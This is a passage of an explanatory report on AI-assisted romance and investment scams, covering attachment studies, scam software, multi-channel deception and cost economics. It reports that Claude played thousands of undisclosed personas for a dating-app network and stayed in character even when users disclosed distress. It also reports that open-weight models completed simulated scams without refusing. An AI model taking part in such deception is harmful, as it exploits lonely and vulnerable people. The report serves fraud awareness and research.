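People can also grow more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to make some versions warm and personal and others cool and formal. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to four points.

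Yet people felt about six points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month with every version. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily chats. An emergency like one of Donnie's similarly raises the prospect of losing someone. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and very intense warmth put people off.

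In the longer study, participants' sense that the chatbot understood them fell by about 1.7 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. If the same thing happens when people think they are talking to a human, the high ratings that Gressel and colleagues measured after seven days might not last for months, which would be a problem for an operator. But the participants in the longer study knew they were talking to a chatbot, and many were discussing assigned political topics. A target who believes in the persona may well judge it differently.

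A chatbot's memory of its user seems to matter less to closeness than one might expect. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a questionnaire, and the third's started afresh each day. Closeness grew at much the same rate in all three groups. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that giving the model access to earlier chats made it no more engaging or likeable.

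In the five-day study, people who talked to the chatbot with a memory came to share personal details slightly faster. In a final task, they also accepted a few more of its plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. These effects were small, and the results were exploratory.

Someone faking a romance has to explain forgetting about the target's children, whereas an ordinary chatbot's forgetting is only annoying. In a deception, memory may mainly help avoid suspicion, while regular contact does more to create closeness.

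Averages also hide differences between people. *The User-In-Context Framework* reviews a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who initially trusted a chatbot more, and felt more socially attracted to it, became more dependent on it. The lonely, responsive people whom scam operators continue to target may become more attached than the average participant in these studies.

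### Changing someone's mind

Research on persuasion measures whether a conversation changes what people believe or do, usually within one sitting. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model argued for one side of a question about public policy, investment or health, and participants could then act on their conclusions. The investment task involved a real bonus of about £1. The model changed some beliefs and decisions, but the effects varied by topic and country. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict whether it succeeded.

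A model may already be a better persuader than many people. The same paper mentions research in which models outperformed people who had a financial incentive to persuade. The evidence on personalisation is mixed. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages matched to someone's psychological profile were more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring political arguments added little and that supplying many facts mattered more. A detailed profile probably helps an operator most in choosing whom to approach, what to talk about and which story to tell. It doesn't seem to give him a reliable way to talk any given person into anything.

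### From trust to large payments

Researchers couldn't ask participants in these experiments for a sum that would hurt to lose, because no ethics board would allow it. Kleinert and colleagues did include a game in which participants could send small amounts of real money to their partner. Nearly half sent the maximum, so the game could hardly distinguish between partners, and the researchers left it out of their analysis. People will evidently risk a few euros on a stranger after fifteen minutes, but that is little evidence of whether they would risk their savings.

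The trust an agent builds could still plausibly lead to large payments. Romance-baiting scams work up to a large payment in small steps. Installing an app because a new friend suggests it is much like the first step, and fake profits on the screen later help persuade the victim. Victims can also pay without fully believing the story, as Booth did when she kept paying a man who she half knew did not exist. If attachment is a large part of why victims pay, the studies of closeness measure something an operator can use.

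Installing a free app is nevertheless a poor test of what someone will do with their pension. The user loses almost nothing if the friend turns out to be lying, and people tend to become more careful as the stakes rise. One victim told Gressel and colleagues that they had refused to invest for a long time because it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for any discomfort and, weeks later, asked the victim to help manage the scammer's own account instead. He had to recognise a refusal, back off and return with an easier request. Insiders had this sort of skill in mind when they said that extraction belonged with senior staff, and 127 of the 145 described an organised handover.

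The insiders' testimony is good evidence of how syndicates work, but weaker evidence of what software can't do. They were comparing specialists with junior workers, and a syndicate may have other reasons to keep junior workers away from the money. Workers held by force, for example, might warn the target or try to steal from the scam. Senior staff also run the fake platforms and launder the proceeds, which takes more than conversational skill. Current models can respond to a refusal with sympathy and a smaller request, but it is still unknown whether they can do so well enough to obtain someone's savings.

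An operator may not need an agent to finish the scam. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg that a person could take over at the end, which would also keep the AI provider from seeing the request for money. The agent would then need to build only enough trust for the handover. The person taking over would have to match the rhythm and jokes the target had got used to over weeks. Syndicates already manage this between two people, but none of these experiments tested whether a target would notice the change from a model to a person.

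## Coordinating several channels, personas and human stand-ins

A target who begins to doubt a persona can ask for a video call, look up the trading company he recommends or ask about the uncle who supposedly gives him investment tips. Operators prepare for these checks. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group, apparently in Cambodia, that met men through public comments about golf, then moved them to private messages and later to a more secure app. The persona later boasted of money made on the advice of a relative who worked in finance. Once a man had put money into the recommended trading app, the operators talked up his profits, which made the relative's advice seem sound.

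### Why a second channel persuades

Checking a story against another source is normally sensible because a liar can write anything in a chat but would usually struggle to arrange a working website and a second person who tells the same lie. The check fails when one operator controls all the sources and the target treats them as independent.

Suppose a woman thinks her new friend is equally likely to be honest or a fraud. An honest man would certainly have a broker with a proper website and a relative who could confirm his story. She guesses that one fraud in five could produce a convincing website, and one in five a convincing relative. After seeing the website, she should put the odds at 5 to 1 that he is honest, or 83%. If she then talks to the relative and treats the call as independent evidence, she multiplies by five again and reaches 25 to 1, or 96%. But if every fraud who has the website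 also has the relative, she should stay at 83% after the call. If software lets nearly every fraud produce both, she should stay near even odds.

The operator also tends to supply the link, the phone number or the introduction, so the target may never leave the channels he controls.

Some of the people who confirm a false story may believe it themselves, in which case they have no lie to conceal. A reporter for the news site Indicator got inside a North Korean hiring scam that used a succession of fake companies and impersonated a real cryptocurrency firm. The scammers recruited intermediaries abroad to make the employer look legitimate, and some of these people may not have known it was a scam.

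### One record behind many channels

When a scam operator uses several channels, the notes workers pass to each other have to cover all of them. If the persona writes on WhatsApp that he will be on a plane all Thursday, the "broker" who emails on Thursday afternoon must not mention having just spoken to him. Operators can buy software that handles much of this coordination.

C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates security threats, examined two such products after interviewing scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. Its *Deceptive by Design* (2026) describes one of them, SCRM Champion, which resembles the software that sales teams use to keep track of customers. A worker can send messages on 15 platforms from one dashboard, while an AI assistant drafts replies and suggests follow-ups. In a 2024 advertisement for an engineer, the developers asked for a way for users to share records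 and check whether others in the same network had already talked to a target. The finished product was advertised as able to transfer targets automatically.

The other product, KT Smart Translation, covers 14 platforms and more than 100 languages. It records chats and can translate them into Chinese, so a supervisor can follow a conversation in a language he doesn't read. It also has a role-play chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A worker posing as an engineer, for example, can give the chatbot facts about the profession, which it retains and uses when suggesting replies.

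C4ADS could inspect some of KT's code, but SCRM Champion's was encrypted. C4ADS therefore relied partly on advertisements and the job posting to describe SCRM Champion, and these may overstate what the product could do. The seller, 007TG, closed in December 2025, saying hackers had compromised its servers.

Even a good record omits what was said on a call unless someone takes notes or software transcribes it. A person hired for a ten-minute video chat may also not know a joke that the target and the persona have shared for a month. The resulting slips are fairly easy to excuse, as when the agent in the week-long trust experiment apologised for being forgetful.

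An operator will find it harder to explain away a contradiction with a record they don't control. In the golf case, two of the accounts used pictures of the same American fashion influencer, and a target who found her real page would have had little reason to believe any further explanation. Stone (2026), in *Deepfake Crypto Scams*, therefore advises people to check a request through a channel the scammer doesn't control.

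### The dating-app network

In April 2026 Anthropic discovered that an app studio in China had used Claude to build more than 20 connected dating apps and to play most of the people on them. The studio aimed the apps at Americans and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 users, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. If all of these were replies, writing them in the same two weeks would take nearly 400 people, each sending one every hundred seconds for twelve hours a day.

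The total comes to at most about 94 messages per user, or seven a day. Jean Booth and Donnie averaged 44. The average probably combines many users who soon lost interest with some who talked to the personas constantly.

Users swiped through a feed where roughly three in four profiles were AI personas and the rest were real people, with no way to tell them apart. The studio recruited the real people by invitation and paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. These workers could appear live on camera and follow a user back from a real account, which Claude could not do. A smaller model from another company wrote much of their conversation by suggesting three replies for the worker to choose from. Tapping one cancelled any reply Claude was about to send, so the user didn't get two answers at once.

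A user who had enjoyed a genuine video call with one woman was presumably more willing to believe that the others were real. A few real people could therefore make thousands of personas more credible without knowing anything about them.

The studio instructed Claude never to disclose that the personas were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software invented likes and profile visitors, kept a record of users who seemed suspicious that a persona was automated, and showed recorded clips in place of a live video call if none of the paid workers was free.

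The studio charged for the conversation itself. Messages and matches used up an allowance, which users could refill by buying coins in the app. The studio didn't have to persuade users to send their savings to a stranger, so it didn't need the senior specialists who take over in a compound. Anthropic doesn't say how much users spent.

Some users told the personas about a serious illness or acute distress. Claude stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including a small number where Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, the working text that a model writes before its answer.

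Anthropic points out that the studio's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that no single exchange revealed the payments or the deception. This explains only part of the failure, because the studio told Claude to hide that it was automated and to avoid video calls, which an app that was open about using AI would have little reason to do. A user's distress was also visible within the conversation, whatever the app's business model.

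Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

### Passing the target from one character to the next

When a person takes over from software, an operator can hide the change of voice by introducing a new character. The operators of a scam that OpenAI calls Date Bait did this to young men in Indonesia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says the scam very likely ran from Cambodia.

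The operators first advertised Klub Romantis, a high-end dating and escort service, on social media to men interested in things like golf, yachts and fine dining. A link in the advertisement opened a chat with an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot had the man choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers used ChatGPT and automated software to continue the conversation as receptionists, sending increasingly romantic and sexual messages.

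The receptionist next invited him to join a dating platform called LoveCode or SexAction. It displayed supposedly available women, and a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulated invented clients on completing "missions" and winning prizes. The platform made the receptionist's promises seem true, and the feed made it seem that other men had already benefited.

Once the man trusted the receptionist, she handed him over to a human "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete a series of tasks. Each task cost more than the last and might involve a VIP card, support for a "chosen girl" in a competition, or a hotel deposit. The workers then invented a final fee, such as a "verification deposit", and blocked him once he had paid as much as they thought he could.

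A man expects a receptionist to pass him to someone who sounds different, so the story gave the operators an excuse to switch between software and staff whenever they liked. They kept daily reports listing each target, the staff assigned to him and an estimate of how much they could take in the final payment.

OpenAI judged that the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The workers' messages suggested it took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this, and scam workers may exaggerate to please their supervisors.

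In a separate case, False Witness, the operators targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. They invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the losses. They also impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. A victim who clicked "file a complaint" on the fake FBI website reached a Telegram account posing as the FBI.

The supposed lawyers promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all the money, and claimed the International Criminal Court was supervising them. They then asked for consultation fees, deposits to activate an account, or a 15% "service fee" before they would release the recovered funds. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages and write in American English or the style of a lawyer. Some also used it to forge attorney registration records, bar association membership cards and confidentiality agreements.

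The confidentiality agreements were meant to discourage victims from seeking outside help, which would probably have exposed the fraud. OpenAI's investigators found no evidence of state licences for the firms, and some of the street addresses did not appear to exist. The operators also used the same "attorneys" at several firms, which anyone could discover by comparing the firms' websites, even if each site looked convincing on its own.

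One operation can use several different personas. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that was probably in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city. Its workers posed as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers, and used ChatGPT to make images of passports, legal notices and stock-purchase confirmations. They sometimes combined elements of different scams, so a dating persona might introduce an investment. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. The workers' messages suggested that they were in contact with hundreds of targets.

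### Faces and voices on demand

Most of these characters need only text and pictures, but in a romance the target eventually wants to see and hear the other person. Face-swapping software finds the face of the person on camera and draws another face over it many times a second. Voice-cloning software uses recordings of someone to produce new speech in that voice.

Live face-swapping is common in the scam compounds. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and at least three-quarters described the use of synthetic media, typically in brief "verification" calls with a swapped face. According to Stone, Hong Kong police broke up a ring in October 2024 that had combined such calls with other channels and taken more than $46 million. A woman texted victims that she had added the wrong number, later appeared on video with an AI-generated face, and directed them to a fake cryptocurrency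 platform.

The software has trouble when it loses track of the face. Fortune (2025) reports that a recruiter, Liporazzi, interviewed a job candidate whose eyes and mouth moved unnaturally and out of time with the speech, and whose face was distorted at the edges. She asked the candidate to wave a hand in front of their face, which can disrupt the filter, and the candidate left at once, about 30 seconds into the call. Liporazzi said she might not have noticed if she hadn't read about a similar case beforehand.

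Cases like this don't show how often people catch a swapped face, because someone who was fooled has nothing to report. A swapped face may also pass the hand test, since software improves and the operator can prepare for a well-known trick. Short calls help the operator by giving the software less time to fail.

The listeners who heard synthetic speech in *Human or Machine?* were not trying to recognise someone they knew, so the study provides little evidence on whether a mother would recognise a clone of her son's voice. In a romance scam, though, the target has usually never heard the real voice of the person in the photographs, so the operator only needs a voice that sounds the same on every call. Cloning could let workers on different shifts use the same voice.

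Some video call scams use real footage of a person's face. David (2026), in *Don't Trust a Familiar Face in a Video Call Scam*, summarises an FBI alert about a North Korean scheme called FaceStealer. The attackers take over the messaging account of someone the target knows and invite the target to a Zoom or Teams meeting, where they play secretly recorded webcam footage of earlier victims. A recording can't answer questions, so they claim that the target's audio is broken and offer a "fix" that installs malicious software. The FBI puts the thefts at more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months.

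Insisting on a real conversation before installing anything would help, as would confirming the meeting with the person on a separate channel. Looking for distorted edges would not help here, because there are none. The supposed audio fault is a warning sign, because it gives an excuse for why a familiar person cannot respond.

Stone reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often criminals use AI, because victims can mention it only if they know or suspect it played a part, and the best imitations give them no reason to suspect it.

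Operators also hire people to appear on camera. Frank on Fraud's *The AI Model That Scammed My Mom Wants A New Job* describes a Telegram channel where hundreds of men and women posted videos of themselves to find work with scam companies. The industry calls them "AI models", although they are real people who make video and voice calls and let scammers use their pictures. The blogger recognised one, "Remina", from an attempt to defraud his mother two months earlier.

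An advertisement in Frank on Fraud's *Beautiful Scammers For Hire. Will Travel Too* offered "real-life models" as stand-ins for video calls, identity checks and meetings in person. Such advertisements show that people are selling the service, but not how many operators buy it. A hired person can pass live checks such as waving a hand in front of her face or picking up an object, and a target who has met her will find it very hard to believe that another person or software is writing the messages.

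### What compound workers still do themselves

Workers in the compounds mostly use AI by pasting the target's messages into ChatGPT and asking for a reply, a translation or a more polished version of their own draft, perhaps in the style of an upper-class professional. Thirty of the 34 insiders said they reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

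Fuller automation was less common. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described trials in which software varied the opening messages, managers shared collections of prompts, or one worker used AI to answer several targets at once. The interviews took place in late 2024 and 2025, so the share may well be higher now.

The Associated Press obtained tens of thousands of leaked files and interviewed three dozen current and former scammers. Its article *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old from Singapore, and had four days to make each target fall in love. He said he typically chatted with more than 100 people in a shift, across dozens of profiles, while supervisors with electric batons walked among the desks. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue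 of harms involving AI, reports that he used KT's translation software.

Records that Koorimannil smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, or almost 1,700 a day. At that rate, most of them can have received little more than an opening message. He could still approach a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina without knowing either man's language.

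Some workers target a narrower group. For *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), Reuters interviewed Okindo, a Kenyan who described using ChatGPT while held in a compound. He said he looked for American estate agents on property websites and approached dozens a week, posing as a wealthy investor. Reuters couldn't verify every detail, but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among the Kenyans freed from compounds.

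Buyers of the two software suites took in tens of millions of dollars, according to a blockchain analysis by TRM Labs for AP. That figure doesn't show how much the software increased their takings, since many of them might have made money without it.

Compounds, Date Bait and the dating apps divide the work between people and software in different ways:

| Task | Compounds described by insiders | Date Bait | Dating apps |
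|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Workers, with some trials of automated greetings | Advertisements and a chatbot | The app's feed |
| Daily conversation | Workers, with AI drafting and translating | Workers using ChatGPT, and automated chat | Mostly Claude, without a person |
| Proof on video | Workers with swapped faces, or stand-ins | None described | Paid people, or recordings |
| Taking the money | Senior staff | Human "mentors" using ChatGPT | Coins sold through the app |

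Software can therefore run the text conversation with little or no human help, as the dating apps show, and it already handles most translation. People still do most of the live video, even when software changes their faces, and press targets for large payments. The dating apps could leave payment to software because each purchase was part of using the app. A scammer who wants a target's pension has to deal with the target's doubts, and perhaps with a daughter or bank clerk who objects.

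In most compounds, a worker is still involved even in the text conversation. Eric Huber, who investigates fraud for TD Bank, showed an audience in August 2026 a tool called Editone, which drafts replies from the profiles of the victim and the persona and includes voice cloning. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) reports that Huber described such tools as helping "some poor person do the scamming", not as automating the scam. The insiders said compounds kept that person because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model to do the job.

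## What a campaign costs and whom it becomes worth targeting

The insiders who said that forced labour was cheaper than a model were talking only about the cost of the conversation. An operator also has to pay for accounts, a website, supervisors and a way to move the money, and language models have lowered those costs much less.

### What the operator pays for

A scam compound's largest cost is probably its workers' time and the expense of keeping them there. An operator who uses a model pays for computing instead. Hosting companies charge for each token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word, that the model reads or writes. The model reads far more than it writes because it has to reread the persona's life story and the earlier messages for every reply.

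Spokoyny and colleagues published the bill for Chatterbox, their system for talking to scammers. Chatterbox used Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, through a hosting company that charged $0.60 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written, with a discount for text the model had already processed. At its busiest, Chatterbox read about 90 tokens for each one it wrote. A month's use came to $72.61. If spending stayed near that rate for the seven weeks in which Chatterbox talked to 568 scammers, each conversation cost about 20 cents.

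Gressel and colleagues report that workers often set up dating and social media profiles with bought identities, which cost $70 to $100 each. One identity costs as much as several hundred of Chatterbox's conversations, but an operator can spread that cost over everyone the account contacts before the platform closes it. A $200 replica trading site can also serve many targets.

Other costs depend on the size of the business. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) describes scam centres in prisons, private flats and small offices as well as large compounds. It lists political protection among six things that help the centres grow. A couple of people in a rented flat presumably spend less on protection than a compound does.

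The table gives an invented example of what an operator might spend on each target who keeps talking after the first exchange. One target in twenty reaches a senior specialist, whose work costs $200 each time, or $10 averaged over all the targets.

| Cost per target (illustrative) | Mostly by hand | Mostly by software |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | $160 | $1 |
| Supervision | $23 | $2 |
| Accounts and identities | $4 | $4 |
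| Website, calls and other channels | $3 | $3 |
| Specialist who takes the money | $10 | $10 |
| Total | $200 | $20 |

In this example, software reduces the conversation's share of the cost from 80% to 5%. A free model would save only one more dollar. The table leaves out laundering because launderers commonly take a share of the proceeds, which reduces the gain rather than adding to the cost.

### The break-even rule

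Suppose a campaign costs c, succeeds with probability p and brings in G when it succeeds. It is profitable on average if pG is greater than c, so the break-even gain is c/p. If 5% of targets reach the specialist and one in five of those pays, p is 1%. The operator then needs $20,000 from each victim to break even if a campaign costs $200, but only $2,000 if it costs $20. To lose $20,000, a victim usually needs savings or something to borrow against, but many people could find $2,000 with a month's pay or a credit card.

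The rule is just as sensitive to p. If the software persuaded only one person in a thousand, the smallest worthwhile gain would be back at $20,000 and the operator would have gained nothing by automating. G also counts only what the operator keeps, so if launderers took a fifth, he would have to take $2,500 from the victim to keep $2,000.

Operators who rely on people have to be choosier than this rule suggests. A worker with time for twenty targets will drop one who might bring in a small profit if a richer one is waiting, whereas software can talk to both. People whom compound workers now drop, such as those who answer rarely or have little money, may therefore be worth keeping. An operator using software only has to compare, at each point, what the target might still pay with what it would cost to continue. If continuing costs a few cents, the operator can leave a silent target alone for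 a month and then write again.

Some British figures fit this pattern. SmarterArticles' *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z* (2026) reports that the number of romance scams reported to Lloyds Banking Group rose by 24% in the year to August 2026, while the average loss fell by 20% to £4,078. The total lost therefore barely changed. Reports from people aged 18 to 24 rose by 59%, although people over 65 still accounted for 55% of the money lost. Scammers may be seeking smaller sums from more people, but younger victims may also have become more willing to report. The figures don't show how many of the scams used AI.

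### Why most people used to escape

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), by Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, explained why attackers left most people alone. Nearly two billion people used the internet at the time and many neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year.

His explanation begins with the difference between scalable attacks, which cost nearly the same however many people they reach, and targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need to take more from each. They have to look for people who have far more than average and whom they can identify from the outside. Since wealth is concentrated among few people, they ignore almost everyone.

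In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) later classed labour-intensive deception and personalised phishing as attacks that don't scale. Generating one tailored phishing email now costs $0.002 to $0.004, according to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*. Long conversations still don't meet Herley's definition of scalable, because doubling the number of targets roughly doubles the tokens used. But if each conversation costs cents, an operator can afford so many that the distinction matters much less.

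In Herley (2012), *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, the subject is the effort that scammers waste on people who never pay. The expected return is:

expected return = N × (d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C)

Here N is the population size and d is the share who would pay if attacked. The scammer attacks a share t of the people who would pay and a share f of everyone else. G is the profit, after costs, from a person who pays, and C is the cost of a failed attempt. If he attacks everyone, t and f both equal 1, and he makes money only if d is greater than C/(G + C). With a cost of $20 and a profit of $1,980, this threshold is 1%, as in the break-even example.

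If fewer people than that would pay, the attacker has to choose targets by visible but imperfect signs, such as someone's job or address. He profits most by attacking only people whose chance of paying is above C/(G + C), which means passing over many who would have paid.

Suppose that one person in a thousand would pay, that a success brings in 20 times what a failure costs, and that, given one payer and one non-payer, the scammer can pick out the payer 95% of the time. In Herley's model, he does best by attacking about 30% of the payers. If his costs fall to a tenth and nothing else changes, he does best by attacking 68%. In a city of a million people, the number of victims rises from about 300 to 680, while the number of people he attacks rises from about 2,500 to 32,500. Nearly all the additional targets never pay, but some may spend weeks in a relationship with someone who doesn't exist.

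Lowering the cost of each attempt also helps scammers who start with little money. In another of Herley's examples, each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds. A scammer with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At $2 an attempt, that chance falls below 1%.

Herley also describes why scammers struggle to learn whom to attack. They need many examples of victims to recognise the signs, but they can't find many victims until they know the signs. An operator whose software can talk to tens of thousands of people gets those examples much more easily.

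### Why a scammer might want to sound implausible

On one website that catalogued scam emails, Herley found that 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. Many people already associated Nigeria with scams, but Herley argued that the scammers benefited from putting most people off. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply begins a long correspondence. Someone who answers an absurd story about stolen millions is more likely to pay than someone who answers a plausible one, so the scammer wastes less time on people who will back out.

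Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Newcomers may copy a cheap and familiar format, and a small number of more plausible emails may make more money. The objection is fair, because Herley's model shows only that screening people out could be profitable, not that scammers choose their stories for that reason.

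If he is right, scammers have less reason to sound absurd when software handles the replies. They can send a believable first message and let an agent talk to everyone who answers. A sceptic who backs out after three weeks costs them a few cents, unless she reports the account or has taken up a specialist's time. People who expect scams to begin with a ridiculous story would lose that warning.

### Measuring an automated romance scam

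In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) give the most direct estimate of what automation costs. They built an artificial online world and had AI agents try to run romance scams in it. The world included a dating service, a social network and webmail, according to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026). A scam counted as complete if the agent sent an email asking for a bank transfer and giving payment details. Software judged how far each agent had got, and people checked its judgements.

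The researchers ran 19 models ten times each. Of the 190 runs, 21 (11%) reached the payment request, all with open-weight models. The leading closed models, which outsiders can use only through their developers, generally stopped earlier, which the researchers attribute to safety features. Very small models weren't capable enough, but some medium-sized open-weight models were and didn't refuse.

The 11% is an average over very different models, so it doesn't show how often an operator would succeed with the best of them. With only ten runs, a model that failed every time could plausibly still succeed in a quarter of attempts. The researchers also used the same set-up for every model and didn't try to get round safeguards. An operator who adapted the set-up to a particular model or worked around its safeguards might get further.

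Successful runs cost about $0.20 each on average, and the average across runs was about $0.30. Including failures, all 190 runs would cost $57 at $0.30 each, or about $2.70 for each payment request. An operator would soon stop using the models that failed, so he would probably pay between $0.20 and $2.70 per request. Even $2.70 is much less than the price of a bought identity.

Francis and colleagues conclude that agents could reduce the cost of a scam by more than 90%, which is more plausible for the conversation than for the whole operation. The whole operation's cost could fall that far only if the work that software replaces made up more than 90% of it. In the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff worked on contact and trust-building. Replacing all of them with a free model would cut the payroll by 87% if everyone cost the same, and by less if senior staff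 cost more. The operation would still have to pay for accounts and websites. The invented figures in the table above reach a 90% saving only because conversation and supervision account for $183 of the $200.

### What compliant targets and short runs leave out

The researchers programmed the simulated targets to comply so that they could watch the agents go through every stage. That makes sense for measuring cost, but the experiment can't measure p, the probability that a real person would pay. At $0.20 a run, an attacker has to take $20 from each victim to break even if one person in a hundred would pay, and $20,000 if only one in a hundred thousand would.

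Other simulations have the same limitation. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten models on a marketplace scam in which a seller asks for money in advance. When the simulated buyer was credulous, 227 of 255 completed conversations (89%) ended in payment. That figure depends heavily on how the researchers designed the buyer, so we can't treat it as the success rate with real people.

A short run also leaves out most of what happens in a long campaign. The agent doesn't have to remember a sister's name for eight months or explain why it can't appear on video, and no platform closes its account halfway through. Francis and colleagues suggest testing longer conversations, less compliant targets, account bans and teams of people and agents.

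Length alone probably wouldn't make the conversation expensive. Jean Booth and Donnie exchanged 10,449 messages in 237 days. If a model had written half of them as Donnie, reading 10,000 tokens before each reply, it would have cost about $32 at Kimi K2's undiscounted price. That is 160 times the cost of a successful run in the experiment, but very little next to the $90,000 Booth lost. It is much less certain that a model could have kept her in the relationship that long.

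### Forced labour and model prices

The same calculation helps explain the insiders' claim that forced labour was cheaper. At one message every hundred seconds, a worker would need about 145 hours to write Donnie's half of the conversation. A model that did it for $32 would be cheaper than any worker who cost more than 22 cents an hour, or $2.64 for a twelve-hour shift. Food, housing and guards probably cost more than that, even for a trafficked worker who receives no wages.

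But model prices vary widely. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* bases its estimate for an OpenAI model on $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At those prices, Donnie's half would cost about $530, or $44 a shift, which makes the insiders' claim quite plausible. The insiders were speaking in late 2024 and 2025, mostly about workplaces that used ChatGPT. Cheap open-weight models weaken their claim considerably.

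A syndicate with a compound has already paid for the buildings and guards. Another hour of work from a captive costs it almost nothing, so it may keep using forced labour even where a newcomer would choose software. The savings from software may therefore matter most to small groups that have never had a compound. They could run many conversations without holding anyone captive, and they would leave fewer witnesses.

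Heiding and colleagues made a similar comparison for phishing emails. Researching each person by hand took them about 23 minutes, or nearly $8 of labor at an illustrative wage of $20 an hour. They estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences. The advantage is smaller with few recipients, because building the tool costs the same however many people it targets. Their comparison is most relevant to the contact stage.

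### What becomes scarce next

When conversation is cheap, an operator who writes to strangers is likely to run short of accounts first. Suppose an $85 identity lasts 500 opening messages before the platform closes the account. Each opening message then costs 17 cents, nearly as much as a whole successful run in *Cheap Date?* If the platform closes the account after 50 messages, each costs $1.70.

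The real cost may be lower than this. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the trafficked worker whose records AP obtained, approached almost 1,700 people a day. If each account lasted only 500 messages, he would have used up about $290 worth of identities a day. That seems a lot to spend on one worker, so his accounts probably lasted longer or cost less.

AI may also make accounts easier to obtain. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the security firm Human Security that AI is dramatically lowering the barriers to running a phone farm, a collection of phones that one operator uses to control many accounts. SmarterArticles describes ProKYC, a kit that Nigerian fraud rings use to forge the selfies banks ask customers to take with an identity document. Such tools can help an operator obtain bank accounts, which he also needs to move money.

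Moving money was already the main limit on bank password theft, an older kind of fraud. In Herley's account, thieves could steal passwords easily, but banks could reverse the transfers once they discovered the fraud. The thieves needed money mules, who receive stolen money and send it on in a form the bank can't reverse. Each mule was useful only once or twice, so the fraud could grow only as fast as thieves recruited new ones.

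Romance-baiting scams avoid part of this problem because the victim sends the money, often as cryptocurrency. Investigators traced $75 billion through scam-linked accounts, so launderers can probably handle very large sums. But taking less from more people would give them more work. Collecting $1 million takes 50 payments of $20,000 but 500 payments of $2,000. Each payment gives a bank another chance to intervene, and a bank that must reimburse victims has more reason to do so. The Chinese dating-app studio instead sold coins through its apps, so it didn't have to move victims' savings, but it depended on the app stores.

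Victims' attention is limited too. Someone who exchanges 44 messages a day with one persona has little time for another. If many operators pursue the same lonely people, each persona gets less of their time and p falls. No operator has much reason to hold back, because a competitor would approach the same people anyway. People might also become more suspicious. In a survey that Amerhauser and Goodwin cite, 57% of adults worldwide said they had experienced a scam in 2025. But familiarity may not protect people much. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's 2010 talk, noted that phishing was still thriving after nearly 20 years.

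Accounts are probably the most immediate constraint, because an operator needs them before he has earned anything. For operators who already have plenty of accounts and take large sums, moving the money is probably the bigger constraint. Victims' attention might not become a serious limit until these campaigns are far more common.

### Operators who want something other than money

The break-even rule works best for an operator who can drop one target and try another. An abusive former partner wants a particular person and will persist even if she has little money or answers slowly. Herley therefore treats non-financial attacks separately. An attacker who only wants a celebrity's password is done once he gets it, while a thief still has to turn the password into money.

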